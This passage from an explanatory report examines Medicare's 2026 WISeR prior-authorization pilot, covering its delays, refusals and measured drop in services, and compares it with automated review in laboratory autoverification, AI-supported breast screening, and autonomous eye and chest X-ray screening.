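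Hospitals in Washington state reported that procedures they used to complete within two weeks were taking four to eight weeks, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2026). The senator opposes the programme, and the figures come from the state's hospital association. They are consistent with what a surgical clinic in Richland told Fu, which was that answers took two or three weeks until mid-February and about a week from then on. After getting an answer, the clinic waited another two or three working days for the number it needed to go ahead.

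Virtix acknowledged the early delays and blamed an unexpectedly high volume of requests. It told the Seattle Times that it uses AI only to approve requests and that a board-certified physician takes part in every refusal. If so, its low approval rate created more work, because every request the software couldn't approve needed a physician. At 21 files a day, the pace of the hypothetical nurses, 20,000 refusals in three months would keep about 16 people busy full time.

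One of those refusals went to Keith Magnuson, who is 83 and can walk barely 100 yards because of a narrowed spinal canal. His doctor planned to relieve the pressure with a procedure that included a steroid injection. Virtix refused the injection in February, which held up the whole treatment. Fu spoke to two independent specialists, one of whom always adds the injection. The other usually doesn't, though he didn't consider it wasteful. Because competent clinicians disagree about this treatment, the invented insurer would have sent the request straight to a specialist who could phone Magnuson's doctor. Under WISeR, his doctor had to ask for that conversation after the refusal.

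In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS had decided not to delay the start, Innovaccer said it would affirm every request automatically until the software was ready. This is safer for patients than refusing every request or letting requests pile up, but it defeats the purpose of the review. It also doesn't seem to have prevented delays. In a March survey, several Ohio doctors described patients in pain whose requests had gone unanswered for weeks, and one doctor was still waiting for a tracking number after a month and a half.

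Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, also called the rollout "aggressive", according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, didn't comment on the schedule. He said the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

CMS acted on the complaints in the first three months by asking four of the six companies for information or corrective action plans. In the summer it required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that this finding concerned speed, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

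### The programme in December 2026

WISeR is still running in all six states as its first year ends. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before launching it, according to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. A House committee took a step towards blocking the programme in June, but on 16 July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to overturn it. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to wind it down by 31 December.

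A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists services that might be added to the program in later years, including MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances. Some of these can't wait three days, so delays like those in the first year would do far more harm.

### Fewer treatments, of unknown value

The best evidence on WISeR's effects is a research letter that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in JAMA on 26 October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes the design. The data came from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics, with over 310 million patient records. For each state, Neprash and Barnett counted the monthly visits at which traditional Medicare patients received a WISeR service. They then compared the change from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026 in the six WISeR states with the change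 everywhere else. This difference-in-differences method removes any trend that affects all states equally.

| Service | Change in monthly visits | Change relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

If the changes are averages per state, they add up to about 6,000 fewer visits over six months in these records. Services that didn't need authorization showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. That makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall, rather than a general decline in care in those states.

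The study can't show whether the patients needed the treatments they didn't get, as Neprash said. The missing visits could be due to correct refusals, wrong refusals, requests that doctors never made because of the paperwork, and treatments delayed until after June. Some patients may have gone elsewhere. One Oklahoma farmer told KFF Health News that he might get his injections in Kansas, which would lower the count in a WISeR state and raise it in a comparison state.

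A CMS official who expected a lot of waste could read a 15% fall as a success, while a pain specialist could see thousands of people left in pain. To find out which reading is right, somebody would have to follow the patients or have independent clinicians review their files.

### What WISeR can't show about routing

Most of this evidence is about prior authorization itself. Before 2026 these treatments needed no approval, so any review would have added a wait and some refusals, even without AI. No state introduced the same requirement with human reviewers alone. Comparing the six companies wouldn't isolate the AI's effect either, because each works in a different state with different doctors.

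Requiring a clinician for every refusal didn't prevent long waits, because the rule didn't apply to requests that nobody had answered. Treating incomplete requests as refusals made the refusals harder to interpret. The software was launched even though one company had said it wasn't ready, and a staged release would have exposed this with much less damage.

The published record lacks the figures needed to test the routing, including how many requests software approved without a person, how many of those requests did not meet the criteria, and how often a clinician approved a request that the software had not. EFF asked for the companies' AI to be tested for accuracy and bias, and says important questions about these systems remain open.

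### Laboratory results

Hospital laboratories have released results without human review for decades, using fixed rules. The practice is called autoverification. A typical set of rules works like this:

1. The analyser reports any fault, such as a clot or too little sample. A fault holds the result.
2. The software checks for interference. Burst red blood cells leak potassium, for example, so a damaged sample can make a healthy patient's potassium look dangerously high.
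3. It checks that the result lies within the range the analyser can measure, and that a living patient could have it.
4. It compares the result with the patient's previous one. A large jump, called a delta check failure, may mean that somebody mixed up two samples.
5. It checks results against each other. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so it can't exceed total protein.

If every rule passes, the result goes to the doctor. Otherwise a technologist looks at it and may run the sample again.

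In *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (2014), Krasowski and colleagues describe how one laboratory increased the share of results released without human review from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. This reduced the number needing review from 6,000 to 50 per 10,000 results. Many laboratories release a smaller share, often between 60% and 90%, depending on the test and how strict their limits are.

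A simple system releases normal results and holds the rest, but the 99.5% laboratory also released most dangerously abnormal results. Its rules check whether a result is believable, and a very ill patient's result can be believable but far from normal. Holding such a result would only delay treatment, though staff still have to alert the doctor to a critical value. Similarly, in prior authorization, an unusual request with clear evidence may be safer to approve automatically than an ordinary one with a vague letter.

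Before switching a rule on, the laboratory tries it on test results on both sides of each limit and confirms that it holds the right ones. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires this validation, further testing after relevant changes, and a way to suspend autoverification quickly. An insurer could make the altered MRI request described earlier a more precise test in the same way, by using 41 and 42 days of treatment instead of four and seven weeks.

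### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the ones that need only one reader. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, in the higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

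In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers and colleagues reported interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, including those the readers missed and those that grew quickly afterwards.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
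| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard, which allowed a rise of up to 20%, but did not show a real fall.

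The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Screening two years later may have caught some of the extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Longer follow-up should help to distinguish these possibilities. The effect of routing also can't be separated from that of the scores and marks, because the AI group used both.

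Leibig and colleagues studied a design with more automation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their AI cleared mammograms it classified as normal with high confidence, raised an alert for those it classified as cancer with high confidence, and deferred the rest to a radiologist. On its own, the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. In a simulation on past mammograms, the AI handled 63% of examinations. Compared with the radiologist alone, the combination increased the share of cancers detected by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point.

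So a system that is worse than its reviewers overall can still improve the result if it can identify the cases it gets right. But the simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made on an ordinary mix of images. In real use, radiologists would see only the harder images, and people may judge differently when the mix changes, as in the galaxy experiment described earlier.

### Clearing patients without a clinician

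IDx-DR automates more than either breast screening design, because no clinician has to read the images. It checks photographs that staff take at an ordinary doctor's office for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the others return for another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to use, the system prompts staff to take new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018.

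The FDA based its decision on a trial at ten primary care sites, with 819 patients in the analysis. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared for a year | 25 | 556 |

The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, or about 13%. These 25, who should have seen a specialist, made up 4.3% of the 581 patients it cleared. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so without this test they may not be tested at all. The 13% miss rate is harder to justify for patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist.

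In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues ran a commercial tool on past chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The tool missed ten of 1,100 abnormal images (0.9%) but correctly cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more of the abnormalities.

Even so, 7.7% of the 130 X-rays that the tool cleared were abnormal, a higher share than among the patients whom IDx-DR cleared. Most of the hospital X-rays were abnormal, so even a very low miss rate left a noticeable number of abnormal ones among the few that the tool cleared. An insurer should therefore ask a vendor both what share of failing requests the system approves and what share of its approvals fail.

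### What carries over to coverage decisions

| Setting | How mistakes come to light | Who gains from automation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Staff can run the same sample again | Patients get faster results, and staff have fewer to check |
| Breast screening | Missed cancers appear in later diagnoses | Radiologists save time, and some women get an earlier diagnosis |
| Diabetic eye screening | Experts grade better images of the same eyes | Patients can have the test at an ordinary visit |
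| WISeR | A doctor or patient has to resubmit or appeal | Medicare saves money, and the companies keep a share |

In the three clinical settings, somebody can discover a mistake even if the patient never complains. Swedish researchers could count interval cancers because the women stayed in contact with the health system and their cancers eventually showed up. There is no similar record when a patient gives up on a steroid injection. CMS could create one with the random rechecks and claims searches suggested earlier for the invented insurer. It already audits the companies' decisions, so it could start by publishing the audit results separately for requests approved by software alone.

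Although WISeR started in whole states at once, CMS could also randomly assign some clinics' requests to human review only and others to the usual mix of software and people. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of the routing, which the JAMA letter couldn't do. An insurer with 10,000 requests a month could run the same trial on back scans within a few months.

WISeR's delays carry over less directly, because WISeR added a new check, while the laboratories and the Swedish programme automated one that people were already doing on every case. A private insurer that already reviews every MRI request is closer to the Swedish programme, because each correct automatic approval removes a wait. It would be a mistake to reject automatic approval because of WISeR's delays, or to use MASAI's results to argue for requiring approval in the first place.

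Results for coverage decisions would also be harder to trust than the clinical results, which depended on physical facts such as the contents of a blood sample or the presence of a tumour. A clinic can change what it writes once it learns what gets approved, and clinicians can disagree in good faith about whether an injection belongs in Magnuson's treatment. An insurer that copied the Swedish trial would therefore need its reviewers to check some original treatment records as well as the letters, and to record separately the cases on which they couldn't agree.
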